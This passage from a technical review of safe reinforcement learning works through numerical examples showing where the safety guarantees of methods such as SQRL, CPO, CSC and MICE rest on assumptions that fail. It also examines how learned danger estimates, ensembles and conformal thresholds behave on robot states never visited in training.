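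λ/(1 − γ_plan) · ∫ |ρ_new(s) − ρ_old(s)| ds

The functions ρ_old and ρ_new describe how much time the two policies spend in each state. Since L is an average per step, it contains a factor of 1 − γ, which should reduce the multiplier to λ when the discount factors are equal. Even then, with λ = 40, an update that moves 1% of the robot's time to different states adds 0.8 to the bound. More examples from the old policy don't reduce this term. It shrinks only if the policy stabilizes, as Lipton and colleagues expect.

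### What SQRL needs in order to be safe

The theorem of Srinivasan and colleagues concerns failures, and it applies during training. Every filtered policy that the agent uses during fine-tuning should satisfy:

E[γ^T] < ε_safe

T is the number of steps until failure, and ε_safe is the filter's threshold. The theorem doesn't cover pre-training.

A policy's score in any state is the average score of the actions it takes there, so if the filter removes every action that scores ε_safe or more, the average must be below ε_safe. This holds only if the critic scores the policy that the agent is following, and fine-tuning changes that policy.

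Suppose the pre-trained robot took one risky step per shift, with a 7.1% chance of falling, and then retreated. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, the critic scores that step at 0.05, which is below the default threshold of 0.1, so the step is allowed. If the new task rewards the robot for repeating the step, the old critic still scores each repetition at 0.05, but the correct score for the new behaviour is 0.14, which is above the threshold.

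Srinivasan and colleagues rule out such cases with four assumptions, each of which can fail:

1. **The critic is exact** for every state and action the agent has experienced. The surgical robot's critic in the Recovery RL experiments wasn't, as its missed warnings showed. SQRL's exact critic would also describe the pre-training environment, so it could be wrong on a floor with 25% more friction, as in one of the SQRL tests.
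2. **Failure is never a small risk.** Each action either can't lead straight to a failure or does so with a probability above ε_safe. A robot whose wheels slip over the edge in 1% of steps breaks this rule. If it carries on, its score is only about 0.02, but it has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps.
3. **The pre-training data cover** all states and actions that come up in fine-tuning. A four-legged robot that practised at 0.3 m/s may never have been in some of the postures that occur at 0.4 m/s.
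4. **A safe action always exists.** A robot that is already sliding towards the drop may have none. The printed assumption requires only some chance of reaching another safe state, so it would accept an action with a 50% risk of an immediate fall. The filter would block that action, so the proof really needs an action that passes the filter.

The minimum chance of immediate failure in the second assumption must be ε_safe/γ, which is about 14.3% at the default settings. When ε_safe is 0.1, an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption as stated, but the discount lowers its score to 0.084, so the filter allows it.

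With these corrections, the result is much stronger than the theorem. The filter blocks every action that could lead directly to a failure, and an alternative is always available, so the agent never fails and the exact threshold does not matter. But the SQRL agents still fell occasionally during fine-tuning, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed there. Srinivasan and colleagues say that they make the assumptions for the analysis and not in the experiments.

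### CPO and the cost of a policy update

CPO doesn't require small risks to be absent. Its bound covers the policy after each update and relies on the *advantage*:

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

This is the extra cost of taking action a in state s, compared with what the old policy usually does there. If the old policy is π and the new one is π′, the change in expected cost is exactly:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

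The average is over states and actions from the *new* policy, but before the update the agent only has states from the old one. CPO uses the old states and relies on its trust region to limit the harm. The trust region keeps the two policies' average *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, within a small number δ. If the update meets the budget d on the old states, then, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues restate the result:

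J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

To find ε_C, we average the advantage over the new policy's actions in each state and take the largest absolute value over all states. The last term is the price of using old states. At the settings that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used for CSC, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is:

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.0001 × ε_C ≈ 1,400 · ε_C

When the cost is a failure probability, any bound above 1 is useless, so this one is useful only if ε_C is below about 0.0007. Keeping the last term under 0.03 requires an ε_C of about 0.00002.

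Suppose an update makes the parcel robot 1 percentage point more likely to step right from the strip beside the drop, where a right step means a fall and a left step is safe. Then ε_C is about 0.01, and the last term is 14. The true increase in risk might be tiny, since the robot may rarely visit that strip, but the bound is calculated as if the robot could be in the worst state at any time. Limiting the KL divergence doesn't prevent this, because the limit applies to an average over the states the old policy visited, so the robot's behaviour can still change a lot in a state it rarely visits.

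The multiplier of 1,400 comes mostly from the discount. With the same δ, it is about 13 when γ is 0.9 and 1.1 when γ is 0.7. But a critic with a discount of 0.7 gives very little weight to a fall ten steps away, so the tighter bound applies to a much less useful quantity. The formula supports CPO's general idea that smaller updates are safer, but its numbers don't help predict how often a robot will fall.

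### Whether overestimation closes the gap

CSC uses a similar update with a critic that is meant to overestimate danger. Its Theorem 1 applies after every update, with probability at least 1 − ω:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The term ζ allows for error in the measured failure rate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues make it shrink as 1/N, where N is the number of samples. But the error of an average normally shrinks as 1/√N, and they use that rate in a later proof. With 100 episodes and a true failure rate of 3%, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, more than half of the 3% budget in their main experiments.

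Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantages of the new policy's actions. The theorem subtracts Δ/(1 − γ), so a more cautious critic seems to lower the bound. When γ = 0.99, each 0.01 of Δ lowers the bound by 1.

To get the whole bound below d, Bharadhwaj and colleagues take 2 as the largest possible ε_C, since they cap the critic's output at 1. They then require:

Δ > 2√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ

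At the paper's settings, the first term on the right is 28. But an advantage computed from scores between 0 and 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its error can't exceed 2. Therefore, no choice of the conservative weight α can meet the condition while the cap is in place.

Raising every score equally doesn't help either. If the critic adds 0.2 to the danger of every action in a state, it also adds 0.2 to the state's average, and the two cancel:

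(Q_C + 0.2) − (V_C + 0.2) = Q_C − V_C

Δ is then zero, however pessimistic the critic looks. Δ depends on whether the critic overestimates more for the actions the new policy adopts than for those it gives up.

In the earlier example of the conservative loss, the critic's estimate was 0.25 too high for a step right and 0.06 too low for a step left. If an update moves 10 percentage points of probability from left to right, Δ is 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.06), or about 0.03. If the update moves them from right to left, Δ is −0.03, and the correction raises the bound. The theorem assumes that Δ is positive, which holds in this example only when the policy moves further towards stepping right, the action it has recently started to favour.

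A larger Δ isn't always better, either. A Δ of 0.03 lowers the bound by 3, so if the last term is small, the upper limit on a probability becomes negative, which can't be right. In that case, no policy satisfies the constraint under the pessimistic critic's estimates. The theorem assumes that the update found such a policy, so it doesn't apply.

CSC's action filter comes from the same analysis. Bharadhwaj and colleagues want the measured failure rate plus the estimated advantage divided by 1 − γ to stay within d. An advantage can't exceed the corresponding danger score, so it is enough to limit the score to 1 − γ times the difference between d and the measured failure rate. With γ = 0.99, a 3% budget and no failures in the previous round, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, the highest value possible with that budget. In the first round it is 0, because the algorithm initially sets the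 measured failure rate equal to d. The threshold is so low because it allows for the robot repeating the same risk for about 100 steps, the effective horizon at this discount, which would add up to the full 3%.

The proof assumes that every executed action meets this limit, but that assumption fails when the agent stops after 100 draws without finding one that does. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training but report that the guarantee holds for most of the rest of training.

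Two further theorems depend on the same correction. Theorem 2 bounds how far the agent's return can fall short of the best return after T updates. The safety constraint adds a term to this bound that is proportional to the sum of the Lagrange multipliers so far, divided by T, with a factor K of up to about 5,600 at these settings. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the sum stays bounded because the multiplier strictly decreases. But the multiplier should rise whenever the agent is over budget. Even if it always decreased, it could level off above zero, and the sum would then grow without limit.

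Theorem 3 concerns the total number of failures, which is probably what a robot's owner cares about most. If the designer tightens the budget over time in proportion to 1/√t, the total should grow no faster than √(|S| · |A| · T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is here the number of steps. Four times as many steps would then bring at most about twice as many failures. However, the proof drops the last two terms of Theorem 1 on the grounds that Δ outweighs the other one, which again depends on the condition with the 28. The main experiments also kept the budget at 3% instead of tightening it, and used robots with continuous positions and speeds, for which |S| is infinite.

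### What MICE adds to the bound

The critic in MICE adds an intrinsic cost near remembered unsafe states. Its worst-case theorem, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, is the CPO bound with one extra term:

J_C(π′) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

I is the expected discounted sum of the weighted intrinsic costs, βc_I. MICE adds the intrinsic cost to the cost of each step in the constraint and subtracts only the ordinary cost value, so a uniform addition doesn't cancel as it does in CSC. When γ is 0.99, an extra 0.1 at every step uses up 10 units of the budget, wherever the robot goes.

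The paper describes its bound as tighter than CPO's, which is true for the same update, but the difference is small compared with the last term. With a budget of 25, an I of 5, an ε_C of 0.1 and the same γ and δ as before, the MICE bound is 160 and the CPO bound is 165. A robot that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted cost of 100, so neither bound excludes any behavior.

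The proof also contains a mistake. It derives the reduction by averaging the intrinsic cost over the *old* policy's states, then replaces that average with I, which the theorem defines over the new policy's states and which can differ. If an update takes the robot closer to remembered hazards, I grows, so the printed bound tightens when it should not. Defining I over the old policy's states would fix this, and the bound would still be at least as tight as CPO's for a given update.

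More seriously, the bound uses the *true* cost values. MICE is motivated by learned critics' underestimation of these values, but its theorem has no term for that error. CSC's theorem at least includes the critic's bias, although the bias can't have the effect the proof requires.

The paper also proves that the critic's estimates converge to the correct optimal values. The intrinsic cost doesn't prevent this, because its weight fades to zero. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent stores its values in a table instead of a network, that the learning rates shrink suitably, and that the agent samples every action in every state infinitely often. For the parcel robot, the last assumption means stepping off the ledge infinitely many times. Q-learning proofs normally assume this sampling, but it is awkward for a method meant to avoid such steps. The proof also covers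 only the critic. An accurate critic doesn't by itself ensure that the policy stays within its budget, although the paper concludes that convergence guarantees good performance within the constraints.

Recovery RL has the least theory of these methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues limit their formal claim to known dynamics, where a designer could compute the risk of each action instead of learning it. The claim doesn't cover their experiments, because those used learned critics.

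| Guarantee | What it bounds | When it applies | Main assumptions | Did the experiments meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear model, Theorem 1 | Reward lost to the penalty | At the optimum | Perfect fear model; the best policy is rarely in danger | No, the fear model was learned |
| Derived danger-zone result | Share of time in the danger zone | At the optimum | Perfect fear model | No, for the same reason |
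| Fear model, Theorem 2 | Penalised return lost to classifier errors | At the optimum for a given fear model | Independent examples from the states the agent will visit | No, the visited states shift as the policy changes |
| SQRL | Discounted failure probability | For every policy in fine-tuning | Exact critic, no small risks, full coverage, a safe action everywhere | No, as the paper states |
| CPO | Expected discounted cost | After each update | Exact costs and advantages; an update that meets the constraint | Only approximately |
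| CSC, Theorem 1 | Failure probability | After each update | An update that meets the constraint; Δ above 28 to get below the budget | No, Δ can't exceed 2 |
| CSC, Theorem 3 | Total number of failures | Over the whole of training | The same, plus finitely many states and a shrinking budget | No |
| MICE, worst case | Expected discounted cost | After each update | True cost values; an update that meets the constraint | Only approximately |
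| MICE, convergence | Error of the critic | After infinitely many updates | A table of values; endless visits to every state and action | No |

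## How the estimates behave on states the agent has never visited

Most of these guarantees assume that the estimate is accurate wherever the agent goes. A learned estimate can be inaccurate in three ways. The parcel robot may have crossed one strip of floor a thousand times and fallen on 10% of the crossings, while its critic still estimates the risk at 30%. This is *miscalibration*, which can occur even in the most familiar states. Or the robot may have driven often in the middle of the platform but never reversed there at full speed, so the action is new although the state isn't. Or someone may move the robot to a platform with the drop on the left, where the states are new. More data of the same kind or a simple rescaling can correct miscalibration, but neither improves the estimate near the left edge.

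### What a fear score of 0.9 means

The fear model of Lipton and colleagues trains on batches that are half danger states and half safe ones. Suppose only 1% of the states the robot visits are danger states. There are then 99 safe states for every danger state on the platform, but only one in the batch, so the classifier's odds of danger come out 99 times too high. If F is the output and q is the real share of danger states, the corrected probability is:

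p = q · F / (q · F + (1 − q) · (1 − F))

With q = 1%, this gives:

| Fear score | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

At this share, the scores of 0.1 to 0.5 from the better Cart-Pole runs would mean risks of about 0.1% to 1%. Lipton and colleagues examined those scores by eye and did not report how often the pole fell after each one.

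The correction works only if each buffer is a representative sample of the states it is meant to hold. Implemented as written, the published pseudocode fills the safe buffer mostly with states from early in the episode, and no single value of q can correct for that.

When risks are well below 1%, the score is roughly 99 times the risk, so reducing the fear factor λ corrects the distortion in the penalty. At higher risks the score flattens out, and the penalty can then favour the riskier path. One step through a state with a 50% risk receives a penalty of 0.99λ, while two steps through states with a 1% risk receive a total of 1.00λ. The corrected penalties would be 0.50λ and 0.02λ.

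Miscalibration matters more if the designer means a threshold as a probability. A filter that blocks every fear score above 0.1 blocks anything with a risk above 0.11%, not 10%. To block only risks above 10%, the threshold would have to be 0.917. A designer could also find this threshold by trial and error, because converting scores to risks never changes the order of the states. But the risk that corresponds to the threshold can change. If the robot improves until only 0.1% of its states are dangerous, and the classifier stays the same, a score of 0.917 means a risk of about 1.1%, and the filter has become nine times stricter. A budget on the average fear score has the same problem.

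The horizon classifier of Ju and colleagues draws a fixed share of each batch from an unsafe buffer, which they say helps maintain calibration. But the fixed share distorts the probabilities unless someone corrects for it. They also give an unsafe example less weight the further away its failure is, which lowers the estimated danger. The output is therefore not quite the probability of staying safe for H steps, which is how they interpret it.

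A plain critic trained on uniformly sampled batches avoids this distortion, although its discount still gives less weight to distant failures. Oversampling the transitions that end in failure would introduce the distortion.

### What the training loss requires at an unvisited state

Training fits a network's outputs to the examples in the data, and its outputs elsewhere depend on how it extrapolates. The loss for a fear model or a plain critic has no term for an unvisited state, so it can be fully minimized whatever the network outputs there.

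A fear model's estimate for an unvisited state can be extremely confident. Suppose a simple model's only input is the distance to the drop on the right, and it outputs 0.5 at one metre and 0.9 at half a metre. If its log-odds change linearly with distance, as in logistic regression, its output at ten metres, where the agent has never been, is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. If there is a second drop at that spot, the model still rates it as almost perfectly safe. A larger network could also raise a false alarm at a safe unvisited spot, since nothing in the loss favours either answer.

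*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) warns that a classifier that predicts unsafe events may, on completely new inputs, wrongly conclude that an unsafe environment is safe. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the same tendency in classifiers that judge whether a robot can drive over a piece of ground, which do well in their own domain but are often overconfident outside it.

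A critic can also be wrong at familiar states, because its training target includes its own estimate for the policy's next action. If the agent has never tried that action, the estimate is arbitrary, and training spreads the error to other states. A fear model scores only states, so it can evaluate a new action only by the state that follows.

The conservative critic (CSC) of Bharadhwaj and colleagues partly addresses this gap. In the tabular version of its loss, the increase in an action's estimate grows without limit as the action's share of the recorded data approaches zero. An action that the policy favours but has never tried therefore ends up at the cap of 1. If the policy never proposes the action, nothing raises its estimate.

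CSC's conservative training does not cover new states, because it compares actions only at states in its buffer. Even at those states, the conservative terms never raise the estimated danger of the state as a whole, because adding the same amount to every action's estimate leaves the sum of those terms unchanged. At the left edge, the network may extrapolate the higher danger estimates it learned for unusual actions, but CSC has not trained it to raise its estimates when the state itself is unusual.

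The uncertainty-weighted critic of Bethell and colleagues includes randomly drawn actions in its loss, so untried actions affect training, although the loss as printed lowers their estimated cost. Its uncertainty scores and interpolated targets apply only to stored samples. In the tabular version of the uncertainty formula, with the small constant δ set to 0.001, a state-action pair absent from the batch has an uncertainty of 1,000. An agent could calculate this score before each action to detect unfamiliar state-action pairs, but the published method uses it only during training.

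MICE, from *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, raises the estimated cost of states that resemble remembered unsafe ones. With a single neighbour in the memory, the intrinsic cost before normalisation is about 0.95 at a distance of 0.01 and 0.03 at a distance of 1. Since the memory holds only unsafe states, a familiar safe state and a completely unknown one can both have an intrinsic cost close to zero. García and Fernández, by contrast, had earlier treated every state far from the agent's memory as risky.

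| Estimate | New action in a familiar state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Fear model | No score until the next state | No term in the loss |
| Plain critic | No term in the loss | No term in the loss |
| CSC | Raised if the policy proposes it | No term in the loss |
| Uncertainty-weighted critic | In the loss, but lowered as printed | No term in the loss |
| MICE | Same intrinsic cost as any other action there | Intrinsic cost near zero if far from remembered danger |

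### How a filter selects its own data

An action filter can make false alarms permanent. Suppose the filter blocks any step with a risk score above 10%, and the critic gives a harmless step a score of 30%. The robot never takes the step, so it never collects data that would correct the score. If the critic instead gives a score of 5% to a step with a true risk of 20%, the filter allows the step, and the robot can correct the error only by falling, which takes five attempts on average.

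A calibration check on the robot's own records has the same limitation. The records contain outcomes only for actions that scored below the threshold, so they can be used to check whether a score of 5% is right but not whether 30% is. When a recovery policy replaces a blocked action, the robot records the outcome of the recovery action, not the blocked one.

Srinivasan and colleagues leave most of this learning to pre-training. They argue that the agent must try a diverse set of actions there, including unsafe ones, and they chose SAC because it rewards varied actions. Their fine-tuning algorithm, as published, doesn't update the critic at all, so if the critic misses a danger, even a fall won't correct its estimate. This is one reason their proof has to assume that the pre-training data cover everything the agent meets later.

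A designer could instead let a random 1% of blocked actions through and give each of those outcomes 100 times the usual weight in training. This removes the selection bias, but it exposes the robot to the risk. If 1,000 blocked actions each had a true 30% risk of a fall, the robot would execute about ten of them and fall about three times. Those falls are probably acceptable in a simulator, but not beside a real drop.

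### Ensembles and cautious collisions

Many methods try to detect unfamiliar states by training several networks and checking whether they agree. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent with two policies. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, returns the agent to its starting state. Before each action, the agent checks the reset policy's value estimate and switches to that policy if the estimate is too low. When the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, they interpret the estimate as the probability that the reset will succeed.

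Leave No Trace trains an ensemble of value networks from different random starting weights, because their estimates were expected to be unreliable in unseen states, and compares three rules for combining them. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of a successful reset at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.4. The optimistic rule aborts only if all five estimates are below the threshold, so the agent carries on. The agent also carries on under the averaging rule, because the mean is 0.58. The pessimistic rule aborts if any estimate is below the threshold, so the agent stops.

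A high score here means safety, the opposite of what it means for a safety critic, and this could matter in states the agent has never visited. If the network outputs values near zero for those states, this agent stops, whereas an agent with a safety critic would go ahead. However, networks don't reliably output zero on unfamiliar inputs.

Eysenbach and colleagues varied the ensemble size from 1 to 50 in a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the task and needed many manual resets. Larger ensembles slightly reduced the number of resets. In a small grid world, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, but in the continuous tasks the three rules made little difference. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helps mainly because its predictions are less biased in novel states. This is plausible, but they measured resets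 and rewards, not the accuracy of the predictions. They also acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

Kahn and colleagues instead made early failures less damaging. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predicts whether the robot will collide within the next few steps. It resembles a fear model that also takes actions as input. They train an ensemble of these networks, each on a different random resample of the data. They also use *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, so repeated runs of the same network give different predictions.

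The cautious estimate of the collision probability is:

L(average output + λ_STD · standard deviation)

L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and λ_STD sets how cautious the estimate is. If the average output is −4 and the standard deviation is 3, the ordinary estimate is 1.8%. It rises to 27% with λ_STD = 1 and to 88% with λ_STD = 2. Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before applying L because disagreement at the extremes is hard to see afterward. For example, outputs of −13 and −7 are far apart, but both become probabilities below 0.1%.

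The planner then multiplies the cautious estimate by the square of the robot's speed. Where the collision estimate is uncertain, the planner therefore usually chooses a slow plan, so any collision is gentle. This also reduces the problem of selective data, since the robot can still test doubtful actions at low speed.

A simulated quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. With the term, its crashes were slower. Kahn and colleagues also replaced the uncertainty with a constant, to check whether a fixed amount of extra caution would work as well. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor slower without making it safer, and a constant of 100 made it much safer but far too slow. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate distinguished between situations, at least in this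 simple environment.

The results on real robots were more modest. A real quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but approached its target speed more slowly. A small car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, based on only two complete experiments per setting. Kahn and colleagues note that dropout underestimates uncertainty and that small ensembles often estimate it inaccurately, and the real robots used only five networks. The experiments measured crashes and speed but did not check whether the predicted probabilities matched the frequency of collisions. Each experiment also used the same obstacle throughout, so it tested caution early in learning more than behaviour in a new building.

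Disagreement between the networks also fails to signal danger if they all extrapolate in the same way. For example, three versions of the simple fear model for the drop on the right might have slightly different slopes. At the new drop on the left, their outputs before the logistic function might be −30, −40 and −50. The spread is large, but even with λ_STD = 2, the cautious estimate is below one in 100 million.

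Ju and colleagues average only the lowest safety estimates in their ensemble. If five networks put the probability of staying safe at 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the plain average is 0.76 and the average of the lowest two is 0.5. This too helps only if at least one network gives a low estimate.

### Treating novelty as danger

An agent can also detect novelty separately from danger. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) gave a camera-guided robot a novelty detector and a safe baseline policy. In familiar types of environment, the robot relied on its neural network and drove 50% faster than the baseline. In novel ones, it reverted to the baseline and collected more training data. The 50% figure measures speed rather than safety, and the design needs a fallback that works in untested places, which is easier to provide for a robot that can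 slow down or stop than for one that is already sliding.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) builds novelty into the safety value. An ensemble predicts the next state in a compressed description of the world. If its members disagree by more than a threshold, the method gives that state a negative safety margin, as if the robot had failed. The value equation then passes this margin back to earlier states, so the filter can also block actions after which the robot could no longer avoid the unfamiliar region. For example, a robot on a slippery slope would stop before it started sliding towards an unknown floor. However, this may also prevent the robot from learning that an unknown floor is safe.

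Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, avoid the cost of running several networks. Their safety critic outputs both a risk and an uncertainty in one pass, and a recovery policy takes over if either exceeds its threshold. They set both thresholds on recorded data that they kept out of training. The uncertainty is:

β / (ν · (α − 1))

The network outputs α, β and ν for each state and action. With α = 2 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 1/ν, so ν works like a count of similar examples. A loss term penalises the network for a high ν when its prediction is wrong.

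However, this loss also covers only recorded transitions, so nothing requires ν to be low at the left edge. In 2017, Kahn and colleagues raised the same objection to networks that output their own variance, because such a network isn't guaranteed to output a high variance for unfamiliar inputs. Whether it does has to be tested. Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and on a real robot that inserts a USB plug, in both familiar and changed conditions. They report better-calibrated uncertainty than with dropout or ensembles, and 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with recovery-based safe learning. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the changes tested, and Shithil and Liu don't claim a formal guarantee.

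The risk estimate may be too low even in familiar states. Shithil and Liu convert each training target to log-odds, after limiting it to a range slightly inside 0 and 1. Suppose the limits are 0.001 and 0.999, and an action causes a violation 10% of the time and is otherwise harmless. The log-odds are +6.9 in a tenth of the cases and −6.9 in the rest, averaging −5.5. Converted back to a probability, this average is 0.4% instead of 10%. As with the fear score, choosing a threshold on held-out data can compensate for some of this error, but a designer can't read the output directly as a failure probability.

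The recovery policy learns to reduce the estimated risk without accounting for the uncertainty, so it could steer the robot out of one unfamiliar place and into another that the critic wrongly scores as safe. Shithil and Liu limit this by keeping the recovery policy close to human demonstrations.

### Thresholds from recorded failures

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that limits how often an alarm fails. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a fallback controller should take over from a robot that might spill a bottle.

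Suppose the designer has recorded 99 spills and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. The steps are:

1. For each spill, find the danger score of the actions that led to it.
2. Rank the 99 scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the alarm at the 95th score.

If the next spill is just like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 95 of those places trigger the alarm.

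The method needs at least 19 recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of 5%, and at least 99 to guarantee 1%. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the threshold is set so that the alarm always goes off. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the score were random, an alarm with a 5% miss rate would also go off for about 95% of safe actions.

A designer who has few examples of failure can calibrate on successes, but this controls the false-alarm rate (how often the robot stops unnecessarily) rather than the miss rate (how many failures it misses), which usually matters more when a failure would be catastrophic. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a predictor of a robot's eventual success and stops the robot when the predicted chance of failure exceeds a limit that changes over time. The limit comes from held-out successful runs, so it controls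 only the false-alarm rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) also distinguishes the two rates, and notes that work on miss rates has calibrated a predefined safety function with unsafe samples.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) corrects a learned safety margin. It records how far the estimate exceeds the true margin on a set of calibration states, counts underestimates as zero error, and subtracts a high quantile of these errors from every estimate. If the quantile is 0.3 metres, the robot treats an estimated margin of 0.5 metres as 0.2. The correction for a given confidence level is the same in every state, so an estimate of 9 metres at the unfamiliar left edge is only reduced to 8.7.

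All these guarantees require the new cases to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that any ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new platform breaks this condition, and the filter itself can too. The paper on ensembles of safety filters acknowledges that its robot may switch between the ordinary and safe controllers differently after calibration, so it may visit different states. A designer could recalibrate with the new filter running, but the new threshold would again change which states the robot visits.

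### Fear models and critics on the same unseen states

No published experiment seems to test a fear model and a safety critic on the same held-out states. Bethell and colleagues compared three danger maps with the true ones, but all three came from critics. Ju and colleagues tested a classifier, similar to a fear model, under pushes and on uneven ground, but they compared it with an ordinary learner and a neural barrier function, not a bootstrapped critic. It is therefore unknown which is more reliable on new states. A critic can spread a bad estimate from a new state to familiar ones, but a fear model's estimate at the new state can be just as bad.

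A fair test would start a simulator from both familiar and new states and let the same policy continue from each. Both estimates would need the same horizon and discount, and the experimenters would compare them with how often the robot failed. To measure a 1% risk to within half a percentage point, they would need about 1,500 runs from each state or group of similar states. They would also have to correct the fear scores for the share of danger states, which nobody knows in advance on a new platform. A score of 0.9 means a risk of 8.3% if that share is 1%, but 32% if it is 5%.
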